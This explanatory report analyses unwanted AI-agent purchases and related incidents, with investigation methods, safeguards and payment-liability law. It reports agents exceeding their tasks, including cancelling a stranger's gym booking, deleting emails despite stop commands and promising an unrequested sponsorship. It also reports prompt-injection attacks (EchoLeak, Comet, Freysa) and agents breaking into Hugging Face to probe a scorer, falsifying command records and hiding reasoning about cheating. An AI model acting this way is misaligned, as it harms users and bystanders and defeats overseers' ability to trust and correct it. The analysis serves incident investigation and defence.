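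| Operator missed fees on the checkout page | Cognitive (observation) | It reported a total of $19.68 and missed a minus sign in another task | The final checkout screenshot, the cart and the total in the reasoning |

Missed fees could explain why Operator reported the wrong total, but not why it failed to ask for confirmation. Operator was supposed to ask even when the user had requested the order, so a misread task would explain the whole event only if Operator took Fowler's remark about extra eggs as approval to pay. Several of the explanations may be true together.

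Operator's system prompt makes it less likely that OpenAI forgot to require confirmation before purchases. Less than two weeks before Fowler's article appeared, *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduced part of a copy that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. The prompt instructed the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, including purchases, but not before adding items to a cart or taking "other intermediate steps". Operator therefore had to judge which click was the final one. On a checkout with several pages and similar buttons, it could have mistaken the payment for another intermediate step. But the copy is unofficial, and OpenAI may have changed the prompt before Fowler's test.

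A mistake of this general kind was not rare in OpenAI's tests. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 everyday prompts and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included a wrong item in a food delivery order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90 per cent. The 92 per cent figure from the later confirmation test is an average across different kinds of action, so the figure for purchases could be higher or lower. Neither test shows why the agent failed to ask in a particular case.

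The explanation based on faulty software rests mostly on the word "send" in OpenAI's statement. It could mean that a question got lost on its way to the user, but it could equally be a loose way of saying that the model did not ask. According to the system card, OpenAI wanted the model itself to ask for confirmation. If there was no separate check before payment, no such check could have failed, and the system factor to investigate would be the lack of one.

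Operator had one safeguard that relied on software. Watch mode paused the agent on certain sites, such as email services, when the user became inactive or left the page. It did not pause the agent after Fowler walked away, so either OpenAI had not included Instacart or the pause failed. OpenAI's configuration records would show which.

OpenAI later replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, which it trained on extra examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The extra training fits a failure in the model's judgement slightly better than a software fault, but it is weak evidence about the egg purchase because a company can improve its training for many reasons.

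Published descriptions of the case imply more than anyone has established. The AI Incident Database record states that Operator "reportedly bypassed" a safeguard, and in The Washington Post Fowler wrote that it "actively broke out of safety guardrails". Both phrases suggest that the agent met a barrier and got past it, but on the public evidence it may never have asked for confirmation. "Did not request the required confirmation" would describe the event without implying a cause.

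### The same limit in a security case

Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in the email worked without the user clicking on anything, and Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. The attack is better documented than the egg purchase because both the researchers and Microsoft published accounts of it.

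Those accounts leave gaps in all three categories. The scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious email or stop confidential data from leaving, but its design is not public. Copilot had access to an inbox that contained hostile text, but it is unclear what kinds of email would trigger the failure. The cognitive error is also unclear, since Copilot may have mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

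The remedy depends on which of these happened. If Copilot could not tell the attacker's text from the user's, marking the source of each piece of text more clearly might help. If it could tell them apart and obeyed regardless, this would achieve little without further training. Knowing how an attacker got in does not explain why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues conclude that investigators would need the activity logs, the reasoning text and the records of Microsoft's changes to find the cause and judge whether the fix was adequate.

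### Obstacles to getting and using the evidence

The log may have been deleted by the time someone asks for it. In May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. A customer who checks a card statement once a month could find an unwanted purchase only days before the log is deleted. The longer period probably wouldn't apply, because the customer hadn't breached the policies.

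Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs for longer from the start when an agent handles financial decisions or can access accounts that can make purchases. The second measure would help more in cases like Fowler's, because it works even if nobody complains promptly. However, it also means storing many screenshots of people's shopping, nearly all of which will never be needed.

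OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which they do not store the customer's data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and propose strict limits on who qualifies. Such limits would make missing logs less common but would not recover any. A business that runs a shopping agent under such a contract could still keep its own record, and Ezell and colleagues want deployers as well as developers to retain evidence.

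Privacy limits what a company stores and what it can share. Ezell and colleagues propose publishing a redacted log and giving investigators the full one through a secure channel. No such channel exists yet. If only a regulator could see the full log, the public would have to trust the regulator's analysis, and the regulator might lack the expertise to analyse the log. They therefore suggest partial publication or regular reports on trends.

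Some privacy protections leave gaps in the log. Because of Operator's takeover mode, the log of Fowler's errand would omit what he saw and did while logging in. This gap matters little here, because the agent decided to place the order after he had logged in.

Even a complete log can mislead a reviewer who assumes that the agent's written reasoning shows why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. They also cite an OpenAI study in which models penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide it. If Operator's log contained "the user wants me to order these eggs", that would support, but not prove, the explanation that it misread the task.

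Investigators can test an explanation without relying on the reasoning text by running the task again. They could give the same agent Fowler's errand 200 times in a mock shop, including his remark about extra eggs in half of the runs. If the agent paid without asking in 12 of the 100 runs with the remark and in one of the 100 without it, the remark would very probably have contributed. The experiment would show a tendency, but it could not prove why the agent paid in the run that cost Fowler $31.43.

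Such a test requires the original model, with the same settings and scaffolding. Operator's successor, ChatGPT's agent mode, is a different system, and Instacart's checkout may also have changed. When OpenAI moved Operator to o3, it kept the version for outside developers on GPT-4o. That version might have allowed a rough comparison at the time, but not with Operator's own scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues want developers to preserve system components and records of each version, and to give investigators secure access when an incident is serious enough. Few companies would do this for a single purchase of eggs, but a preserved version could be used to investigate every complaint about the same release.

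Companies may also hesitate to document a failure while their liability is uncertain. Ezell and colleagues call for clearer legal guidance and acknowledge that their scheme relies on voluntary cooperation where no law requires it.

### What outsiders learned from logs in 2026

The most extensive outside review so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI gave access to two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and to a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises. They studied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they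 questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The transcripts showed a motive that Hugging Face could hardly have worked out from its own servers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already found a way to generate the secret codes needed to pass, but believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes they had obtained improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts this way.

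Under Ezell and colleagues' method, the impossible tasks count as a contextual factor and the belief about the scorer as an error of understanding. Outsiders found both because they could read the reasoning and compare it with how the test really worked.

METR learned much less from this access about system factors. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of the main model's training. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took instructions from one another, but METR could not pursue this. It also could not run new tests on the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident. A model can become unavailable within weeks, even when the investigation is a high priority.

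The choice of logs also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the limitations of this sample, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then substantially revised and expanded its report. Without falsifying anything, a developer could mislead a reviewer in the same way by handing over only the transcript of the final click.

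Some agents have falsified their records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had secretly substituted another. All the cases it found were small and obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Nothing suggests that Operator did anything similar. The finding gives reviewers a reason to compare an agent's log with a record the agent cannot alter. For a purchase, the shop and the card issuer each hold such a record.

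The volume of material also weakened the review, because METR relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that took some time to catch, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. A small purchase would be much easier to review. Operator completed Fowler's errand in under ten minutes, so one person could probably read the whole log.

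OpenAI also set the dates under review and could redact any information that was not public. METR reports that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but admits that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and suggested that the law should require this for severe incidents.

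Outside access is not yet routine even for serious cases. Anthropic has since published its own report on actions that its Claude models took on other organisations' systems, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which draws on Bloomberg. One model sent a false tip about a murder through a police website, and agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Submitting an unrequested form is similar to placing an unrequested order, and to explain either, a reviewer would need the instruction, the page and the reasoning before the final click.

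A $31 grocery order doesn't justify sending three researchers to a company for six days. OpenAI already has part of a simpler process for small cases. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the relevant log. If OpenAI sent the customer a redacted copy of the steps before the payment, the customer could attach it to a complaint or a database submission. For the egg purchase, those few steps would probably rule out at least one of the four explanations.

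## Failure modes in the recorded cases and the safeguards that missed them

Most of the other recorded cases have no published log, so reviewers have less evidence to work with. The public accounts are still detailed enough to group the cases by what went wrong and identify which safeguards would have helped. Few of these cases involved a checkout, but the same failures could lead an agent with a saved card to make an unauthorised purchase.

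### Exceeding the task

Andrew Bird, an Australian who works in the AI industry, set up an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular gym classes. The agent soon found a way to book classes long before they were meant to open. In a press account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Genie in the Wild*, Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. As a test, the agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list, then told Bird that he was now third. When Bird asked it to undo this, it replied that it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

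The accounts differ on what Bird requested. In Schneier's version he asked a question, while in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) he asked the agent to move him up. Asking whether something is possible is not an instruction to do it, and even if Bird did ask to move up, he had not agreed to remove a stranger. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), also concluded that he had not explicitly approved the removal. It linked the case to specification gaming, in which a system technically achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) instead describes the agent as "used and misused", which shifts some of the blame to Bird.

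Bird lost nothing, and the only person harmed was a gym member who had no part in the task. The evidence for that harm is weaker than the headlines suggest. Bird's since-deleted post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, said that the agent "could" cancel other members' bookings, not that it had. The account of the member's removal comes from a later report by Australia's ABC News, which quotes the agent's messages. ASD relied on the same report, so its statement is not independent confirmation.

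The claim that the removal was irreversible also comes from the agent, and agents can be wrong about this. According to AgentRisk (2026), whose entry links to reports in Fortune and The Register, an agent on Replit deleted a database and told the businessman Jason Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded. In the gym case, staff might have been able to put the member back on the list by hand.

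### Forgetting a rule or a balance

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary, a process called context compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule the user gave at the start, the agent continues without that rule.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking and ignored her repeated commands to stop, so she ran to the computer it was running on and shut it down. The accountancy body ICAEW reports that she had first tried the agent on a dummy inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she concluded that its size had caused the agent to lose the instruction. She called the incident her own "rookie mistake".

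The extent of the loss is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the agent started deleting them by the thousands. Neither mentions whether Yue recovered any. She is a credible witness to what happened on her own computer, especially since the story does not flatter her. Her explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a log.

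An agent could lose a shopper's rule in the same way. The shopper might write "don't buy anything without asking me" and then have the agent compare 200 pairs of shoes, with each product page adding to the text. A rule in the developer's system prompt is usually safer, because the software supplies it again at every step.

An agent can also lose track of facts, such as how much money it holds. This most likely explains how the $4 cryptocurrency payment became one of about $250,000. On 20 February 2026, according to ForkLog, the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers created a token with the agent's name and gave it 5 per cent of the supply. A user of the social network X then asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat his uncle's tetanus, and it sent him its entire holding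 of the new token. It later posted that it had meant to send him four dollars.

The published causes differ:

| Source | Value of the tokens | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) | $441,000 | The agent misinterpreted a request for a small donation |
| AgentRisk | $250,000 | Software misread the amount of a routine $4 payment |
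| Pash's own account | About $450,000 | A crash wiped the agent's recent memory |

AgentRisk dates its case to 14 February, six days before Pash set up the wallet. If it is the same event, as the amounts suggest, the entry has the wrong date and probably the wrong cause.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, included a technical analysis in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. According to a summary by SolanaFloor, a cryptocurrency news site, the name of a software tool exceeded a character limit, and the resulting error crashed the session before the agent's software could save its recent memory. When Pash restarted the agent, it still had its identity and long-term notes, but its memory no longer included its wallet balance or the source of its 52 million tokens.

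Pash's account is the most detailed and fits the agent's message about four dollars. Anyone can check the transfer on the public blockchain, but the evidence for the crash is his word, and he benefited from the publicity. He wrote that the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day, up from $50,000 three days earlier. The technology company Edge & Node reports that his analysis ruled out a deliberate prompt injection, but the company does not rule out that the affair was a marketing stunt.

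The transfer was irreversible, and the size of the loss depends on how the tokens are valued. SolanaFloor reported that the recipient sold them for only about $40,000, which is about 9 per cent of the OECD's figure. The price was probably low because there were too few buyers for so many tokens at once. In ordinary shopping, an agent that crashed in a similar way could lose its record of an order and place it again.

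### Authority to spend and authority to promise

The Claude-based agent that ran The Wall Street Journal's vending machine had authority to spend. The AI Incident Database lists the newspaper and Andon Labs as joint deployers. According to its entry, losses from free goods and inappropriate purchases exceeded the agent's initial budget. No recovery is recorded in the entry, and goods taken for free would have been hard to get back.

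The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) is a good source for the main events because the journalist took part in the experiment. It is also partly comic, written as a job applicant's résumé, so phrases such as "business now bankrupt" are not financial reporting.

Reviewing the egg purchase only requires asking whether Fowler wanted to buy anything, while reviewing the vending machine case requires judging whether each purchase and price made business sense. In the second case, a confirmation step would have helped only if the person approving had better judgement than the agent, and asking for approval on every small item would have defeated the purpose of the experiment.

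The Decoder suggests that very long chat histories may have overloaded the agent's context, a problem similar to Yue's. A kiosk at Anthropic's office did better and began to make a profit after software updates and tighter controls. Because both changed, the improvement cannot be credited to the controls alone. Anthropic's agents still made strange decisions, including falling for an illegal trade in onion futures.

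An agent can also commit its user to a payment without having access to any money. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small San Francisco start-up, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Star reports that one evening in January 2026 he asked an agent built with Tasklet to arrange it, and went to bed. The agent found and texted people connected with the event, and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

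Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. Some or all of that may not be a loss, since he might have had to pay to attend anyway. The source is fairly strong because a major newspaper names the user and the product and includes comment from the chief executive of the company behind Tasklet. The article does not quote Heyneman's instructions or the agent's messages, so readers cannot tell how firm the agreement was.

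### Hostile content

In the Lobstar Wilde case, a stranger openly asked for money. Hostile content instead tries to change what the agent treats as its instructions. AgentRisk describes a November 2024 case involving Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund and was instructed never to release the money. Players paid between $10 and $4,500 per message to try to get it released. After 481 failed attempts, a player got the agent to treat the function for sending money as the one for receiving it. The agent then used that function to "accept" a supposed $100 donation, which released the whole $47,316.

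The transfer was real and irreversible, but the players had all joined a game whose purpose was to defeat the agent, so the case is closer to a public test than to a theft. The rule held in 99.8 per cent of attempts, but a single failure was enough to lose everything. AgentRisk cites two cryptocurrency news outlets for the case, which makes it one of the site's better-supported entries.

In August 2025 researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could redirect Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, when a user asked it to summarise the page. In the demonstration, the agent fetched a one-time password from the user's email and posted it where an attacker could read it. Brave reported no victims. Some banks send such codes to confirm card payments, so an agent that can read its user's messages might be able to pass that check by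 itself.

### What a confirmation step can catch

One way to build a confirmation step is to train or instruct the model to ask. The step then works only while the model retains the rule and applies it correctly. Yue's instruction to confirm, the freeze on changes at Replit and Freysa's ban on transfers all depended on the model in this way.

Developers can also have separate software hold an action until the user approves it. The model may still misunderstand the task, but it cannot pay without approval. AgentRisk recommends a queue that rejects a transaction if nobody answers in time. After the deletion, Replit announced similar restrictions, including automatic separation of test and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. However, developers must decide in advance which actions to hold, and some are hard to identify. A payment is easy to recognise, but a text message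 accepting a sponsorship looks much like one asking for a coffee.

The table shows whether three safeguards would probably have prevented the harm in each case if they had worked as intended. These are inferences from the public accounts.

| Case | Cost | Approval before payments | Approval before messages and other changes | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's groceries | $31.43 | Yes | Yes | Only if below $31.43 |
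| Gym waiting list | A stranger's place | No | Yes | No |
| Yue's emails | Unknown number of messages | No | Yes | No |
| Vending machine | Hundreds of dollars | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Davos sponsorship | About $4,600 paid, $31,000 promised | No | Yes | No |
| Lobstar Wilde's tokens | $250,000 to $450,000 at market price | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covered tokens |

Requiring approval before payments would have prevented only the grocery order and the token transfer. The broader rule would have covered every case except the vending machine, but it would also interrupt the user far more often. Andrew Lee, whose company makes Tasklet, proposes in The Star's article that an agent should be free to draft any number of emails but should check with the user before sending them. Heyneman would then have woken up to a set of unsent messages, a delay of only one night.

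### How many purchases slip through

Operator had a 92 per cent confirmation rate in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI has since replaced the model, but the figure still shows how quickly small failure rates add up. If an agent correctly asks for confirmation in a share *r* of cases, and each case is independent, the chance of at least one missed confirmation in *n* orders is 1 − *r*ⁿ.

For someone who orders groceries once a week, *n* is 52. The 99 and 99.9 per cent rates below are assumptions for comparison.

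| Share of confirmations that appear | Expected misses in a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Misses in 1 million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4.2 | 99% | 80,000 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 41% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% | 1,000 |

Most of these misses would do no harm, because the customer had asked for the groceries. A miss matters when the agent is about to buy something the customer does not want. Suppose that 2 per cent of the orders agents are about to place are unwanted, or 20,000 in every 1 million. At a miss rate of 8 per cent, 1,600 of those would go through without the agent asking for confirmation. If each cost as much as Fowler's eggs, customers would lose about $50,000.

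That estimate assumes that an agent is as likely to ask for confirmation when the user doesn't want the order as when they do, which may be too optimistic. An agent that misreads "find eggs" as "buy eggs" may treat the purchase as already approved and so be less likely to ask. If the miss rate for unwanted orders were 40 per cent, 8,000 would go through. A developer could report an excellent average even if its agent often failed to ask about unwanted orders, so it should publish separate results for tasks in which the user did not ask to buy anything.

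### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests and grant nearly all of them may stop reading them. None of the cases above is an example of this approval fatigue, because the agents did not ask before the harmful action. A database would seldom record such a case. If a customer approves an order without reading it, the record looks the same as for any other purchase, and a later complaint looks like an attempt to disown it.

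Users could get into the habit of approving every request. In the example above, 98 out of 100 requests would concern orders that the user wanted, so someone who always tapped "yes" would nearly always be right. The confirmation step stops an unwanted order only if the agent asks and the user refuses. If the agent asks in 92 per cent of cases and the user refuses 90 per cent of the unwanted orders shown, the step stops 83 per cent of all unwanted orders. If the user becomes careless and refuses only half, it stops 46 per cent.

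Asking for confirmation more often can therefore let more unwanted orders through. A developer might have the agent ask about many more steps, raising the share of unwanted orders it asks about to 99 per cent. If the extra requests reduced the share of those orders that the user refused from 90 to 70 per cent, confirmation would stop only 69 per cent of unwanted orders. OpenAI's instruction to Operator not to ask before adding items to a cart makes sense for this reason, provided that the agent recognises the final step.

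Grouping approval requests would help with large jobs. Yue could not sensibly have approved thousands of deletions one at a time, but she could have looked over a list and seen that the agent planned to remove too much. A shopper could likewise approve a complete basket and its total, including delivery fees.

Some users would rather be asked fewer questions and accept the occasional mistake. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who lets an agent pay his parking tickets, told The New York Times that human employees make mistakes too. That choice is reasonable when he bears the consequences, but harder to defend when someone else does, as in the gym case. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users or outside services may be affected.

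### Spending caps and restricted cards

A spending cap limits the loss even if the agent never asks for approval. A user can set a low card limit, load a small sum onto a prepaid card or use a card that works at only one shop. A developer can build a similar limit into the payment software. AgentRisk rates limits on single transactions and daily spending as highly effective but cites no test of them, so the recorded cases are a better guide.

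A spending cap stops a small purchase only if it is close to the expected amount. A cap of $100 per order would have let Operator buy the eggs, while a cap of $25 would have blocked them along with many grocery orders that users wanted. A card restricted to grocery shops would also have allowed the purchase, because such a card is meant to work on Instacart.

Removing the saved card would probably have been more effective. Operator was supposed to hand control back to the user for payment details, so Fowler would have had to type his card number before the order could go through. Typing the number serves as a confirmation step that does not rely on the model to trigger it. It adds a minute or so to each order, and it fails if the shop has another way to charge the account, such as store credit.

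Caps are better suited to large errors. AgentRisk suggests requiring human approval for any transaction above a threshold such as $100, which would have stopped the Lobstar Wilde transfer if the software had valued the tokens correctly. It also suggests flagging any payment that differs from the expected amount by more than a factor of ten. For the Lobstar Wilde transfer, this check would have needed a price from outside the agent. If the agent valued its 52 million tokens at four dollars, a comparison with its own estimate would not have flagged the transfer.

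The limit also has to cover total spending. If the only limit is $50 an order, an agent with no record of its earlier orders could place the same one 20 times and spend up to $1,000. Writing a budget into the agent's instructions doesn't prevent it from overspending. The vending-machine agent reportedly lost more than its initial budget, so either nothing enforced that budget or someone added money later.

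Neither a card limit nor a signed payment mandate, which records what a user has authorised, would have helped Heyneman, because the agent needed only a text message to make a promise. A similar control for promises could tell the other side that the agent cannot agree to anything, or block the agent from replying to offers that mention a price. Either would make the agent less useful as a negotiator.

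### Testing for failures without an attacker

Developers can look for these failures before release, but a common kind of safety test does not cover them. InjecAgent, the benchmark that Kumar and colleagues compared with AIR, pairs each of 17 tools a user might give an agent with each of 62 attacks. All 1,054 resulting test cases involve an attacker, but 92 of the failures in AIR did not.

InjecAgent also covers few kinds of product. Kumar and colleagues compared its cases with the 12 kinds of system in AIR and found matches for only three: 434 cases resemble workplace assistants, 434 browser agents and 186 coding agents. None falls under AIR's separate heading for computer-use agents. The matching involved some judgement because InjecAgent runs all its cases in a general test environment, not in real products.

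Only 38 of the 92 records involve a generative AI system that itself acted, and 34 of those 38 caused harm. Another 44 involve other technology, nearly all of it physical machines, and in the remaining ten the agent did not act. The most relevant comparison for shopping is therefore between 38 recorded failures and no test cases. That is still a serious gap, though Kumar and colleagues caution that the number of records should not decide which tests get priority.

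Other benchmarks leave a similar gap. AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases based on attacks. It checks what the agent changed as well as what it wrote. That method would suit a mock shop, where a test could check whether an order exists at the end.

Kumar and colleagues propose tests that vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and its recovery from errors, without any hostile content. The recorded cases suggest what these might look like for a shopping agent:

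| What the test varies | Recorded case | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Yue's inbox | Give a rule against buying, then 200 product pages to compare |
| State | Lobstar Wilde's wallet | Restart the agent after it has placed an order and see whether it orders again |
| Permissions | Operator's groceries | Ask only for a price while a saved card is available |
| Permissions | Gym waiting list | Let the site accept a change to another customer's booking |
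| Recovery | Replit's database | Have the agent place a wrong order and see whether it reports and cancels it |

Each test should also include a version in which the user does want the purchase. Otherwise an agent could pass by never buying anything.

These tests need many runs. OpenAI's 607 confirmation tasks covered 20 categories, or about 30 each. An agent that asked for confirmation in all 30 runs could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that an agent misses fewer than one confirmation in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without a miss. The runs would also have to include long, untidy errands, since Yue's agent had worked on a small dummy inbox before it failed on her real one.

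## Deciding who is responsible and who bears the loss

Better tests and safeguards would reduce unwanted purchases, but someone has to pay for those that still happen. The incident databases list the parties to a case but don't determine who should pay. That depends on payment rules, contract law and the companies' promises, and most of the law predates agents that can make purchases.

### Role labels in the AI Incident Database

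The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI, Instacart, Operator and GPT-4 as alleged developers and deployers of the system behind the egg purchase, and Fowler and "Users of Operator" as the harmed parties. Operator and GPT-4 are products, so they cannot be responsible for a refund. Instacart may be listed because it collaborated with OpenAI on Operator's launch, but nothing in Fowler's account suggests that it built or ran the agent.

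For the gym case, the AI Incident Database lists the user, Andrew Bird, as a deployer. It lists Anthropic, which made the model, and Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, among the developers. The harmed parties include the member who lost a place on the waiting list. The database lists Summer Yue, whose agent began deleting her emails, as both a deployer and a harmed party.

The labels probably differ because of how people obtain these products. OpenAI sold Operator as a finished service and ran it in its own browser. OpenClaw is open-source software that users set up themselves and connect to a model and their accounts. Bird and Yue therefore put a system into operation in a way that Fowler did not. But all three gave an agent a task and access to an account. If an OpenClaw agent had bought the same eggs for Fowler, the database would probably list him as a deployer too, although he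 would have been no more to blame.

The database marks these roles as "alleged", and none of the labels is a finding of fault. In a case from February 2026, a coding agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had closed the agent's contribution. The database lists the agent as a deployer, alongside the unknown person who ran it. The labels are more useful for identifying who may hold evidence than for deciding who is at fault.

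### Three sets of payment rules

In the United States, the payment rules depend on the type of card. Regulation Z covers credit cards, while Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes both with official comments. The relevant parts are *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* in Regulation Z and *§ 1005.2 Definitions* in Regulation E. The European Union still applies its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015).

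| Rules | When a payment is unauthorised | Does it matter if the customer benefited? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation Z | A person other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority | Yes, a benefit defeats the claim |
| Regulation E | A person other than the consumer started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer had not given that person the means of access | Yes, a benefit defeats the claim |
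| PSD2 | The payer did not consent in the form agreed with the payment provider | Not part of the consent test |

Fowler paid by credit card, so Regulation Z applies to the egg purchase. The charge counts as unauthorised use only if it meets every part of the regulation's definition, and each part is open to argument.

### Was there another person?

Operator is not a person under these rules. Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and Regulation Z's definition is much the same. The card issuer could therefore argue that Fowler was the only person who used the card, and that he did so through a program, much as he might through a browser.

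Fowler could reply that OpenAI is an organisation and that its system placed the order from its own computers. This seems the better reading for a hosted service like Operator. It would be weaker for an agent that a customer had set up on a laptop at home, because no outside organisation would have operated it. The same purchase could then be treated differently depending on whose computer the agent ran on, which would make little sense to most shoppers.

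### Did Fowler give it authority?

Actual authority comes from what the customer told the agent to do, and implied authority covers whatever the task normally requires. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe about the agent's authority from the customer's own conduct. The CFPB leaves the question of whether any of these exists to state or other applicable law.

Fowler did not give Operator actual authority to buy. Implied authority is also doubtful, since a person can usually find a price without paying it. However, the issuer could cite his remark about adding eggs to see the final price as evidence of implied authority.

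The issuer's best argument is apparent authority. Instacart received an order from a logged-in account with a saved card, and Fowler had supplied the login. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm article on Mondaq, describes the standard as broad enough that it "arguably covers" an agent acting outside its actual authority. But apparent authority normally applies when an outsider believes that one person is acting for another. Instacart may have believed it was dealing with Fowler directly, in which case the doctrine does not fit very well.

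An official comment on Regulation Z covers a similar situation. If a cardholder gives a card to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, to make purchases and that person exceeds their authority, the cardholder is liable for purchases made before telling the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. For example, a mother who lends her son a card for petrol owes for the concert tickets he buys with it before she notifies the issuer.

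Fowler's case differs because he supplied shop logins rather than a card, and authorised only a search. A customer who told an agent to spend up to $10 on eggs would be much closer to the mother in the example. Oddly, someone who set a spending limit could therefore have a weaker claim than someone who gave no permission to spend.

### Did he benefit from the eggs?

Fowler had been looking for eggs to have delivered, and he received a dozen. An issuer could argue that the eggs were a benefit to him and that the definition makes no exception for unwelcome benefits. Fowler could reply that he had not chosen to buy them, and that $18.24 of the $31.43 went on delivery, other fees, a tip and a bag. His position would be weakest if he had eaten the eggs and strongest if he had refused the delivery or offered to return them.

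Regulation Z has no rule for a partial benefit. An arbitrator might want to charge Fowler for the eggs and refund the rest, but the regulation's definition of unauthorised use applies to the use of the card as a whole.

### What he would owe

Regulation Z caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50 or the value obtained before the issuer was notified, whichever is less. The cap would not reduce what Fowler owes, because his entire bill was under $50. Under the CFPB's comments, however, the issuer cannot impose any liability when someone without authority orders over the internet using only the card number and other details printed on the card. This rule probably covers a card saved in a shop account. Fowler would then owe nothing if the purchase was unauthorised and the full amount if it was authorised.

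An issuer that wants to hold the cardholder liable must first carry out a reasonable investigation. The CFPB suggests steps such as comparing the purchase with the cardholder's earlier spending and checking the delivery address against their home address. These checks are good at detecting a thief, but they would reveal little if an agent ordered ordinary groceries to the cardholder's home without permission. The issuer might wrongly take the results as proof that the cardholder placed the order.

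The issuer can also drop the charge without investigating, which may well be cheaper than investigating a $31.43 purchase. Mondaq describes another possibility, a dispute over goods that the customer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice, the merchant usually bears the loss. Instacart delivered what the order specified, so Fowler would have to argue that he did not accept the eggs.

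### Debit cards and hijacked agents

If Fowler had saved a debit card instead, Regulation E would have applied. Its main test is more favourable to him because it refers only to actual authority. But its definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account. Under the CFPB's comments, the consumer is fully liable if that person had authority to make transfers and exceeded it.

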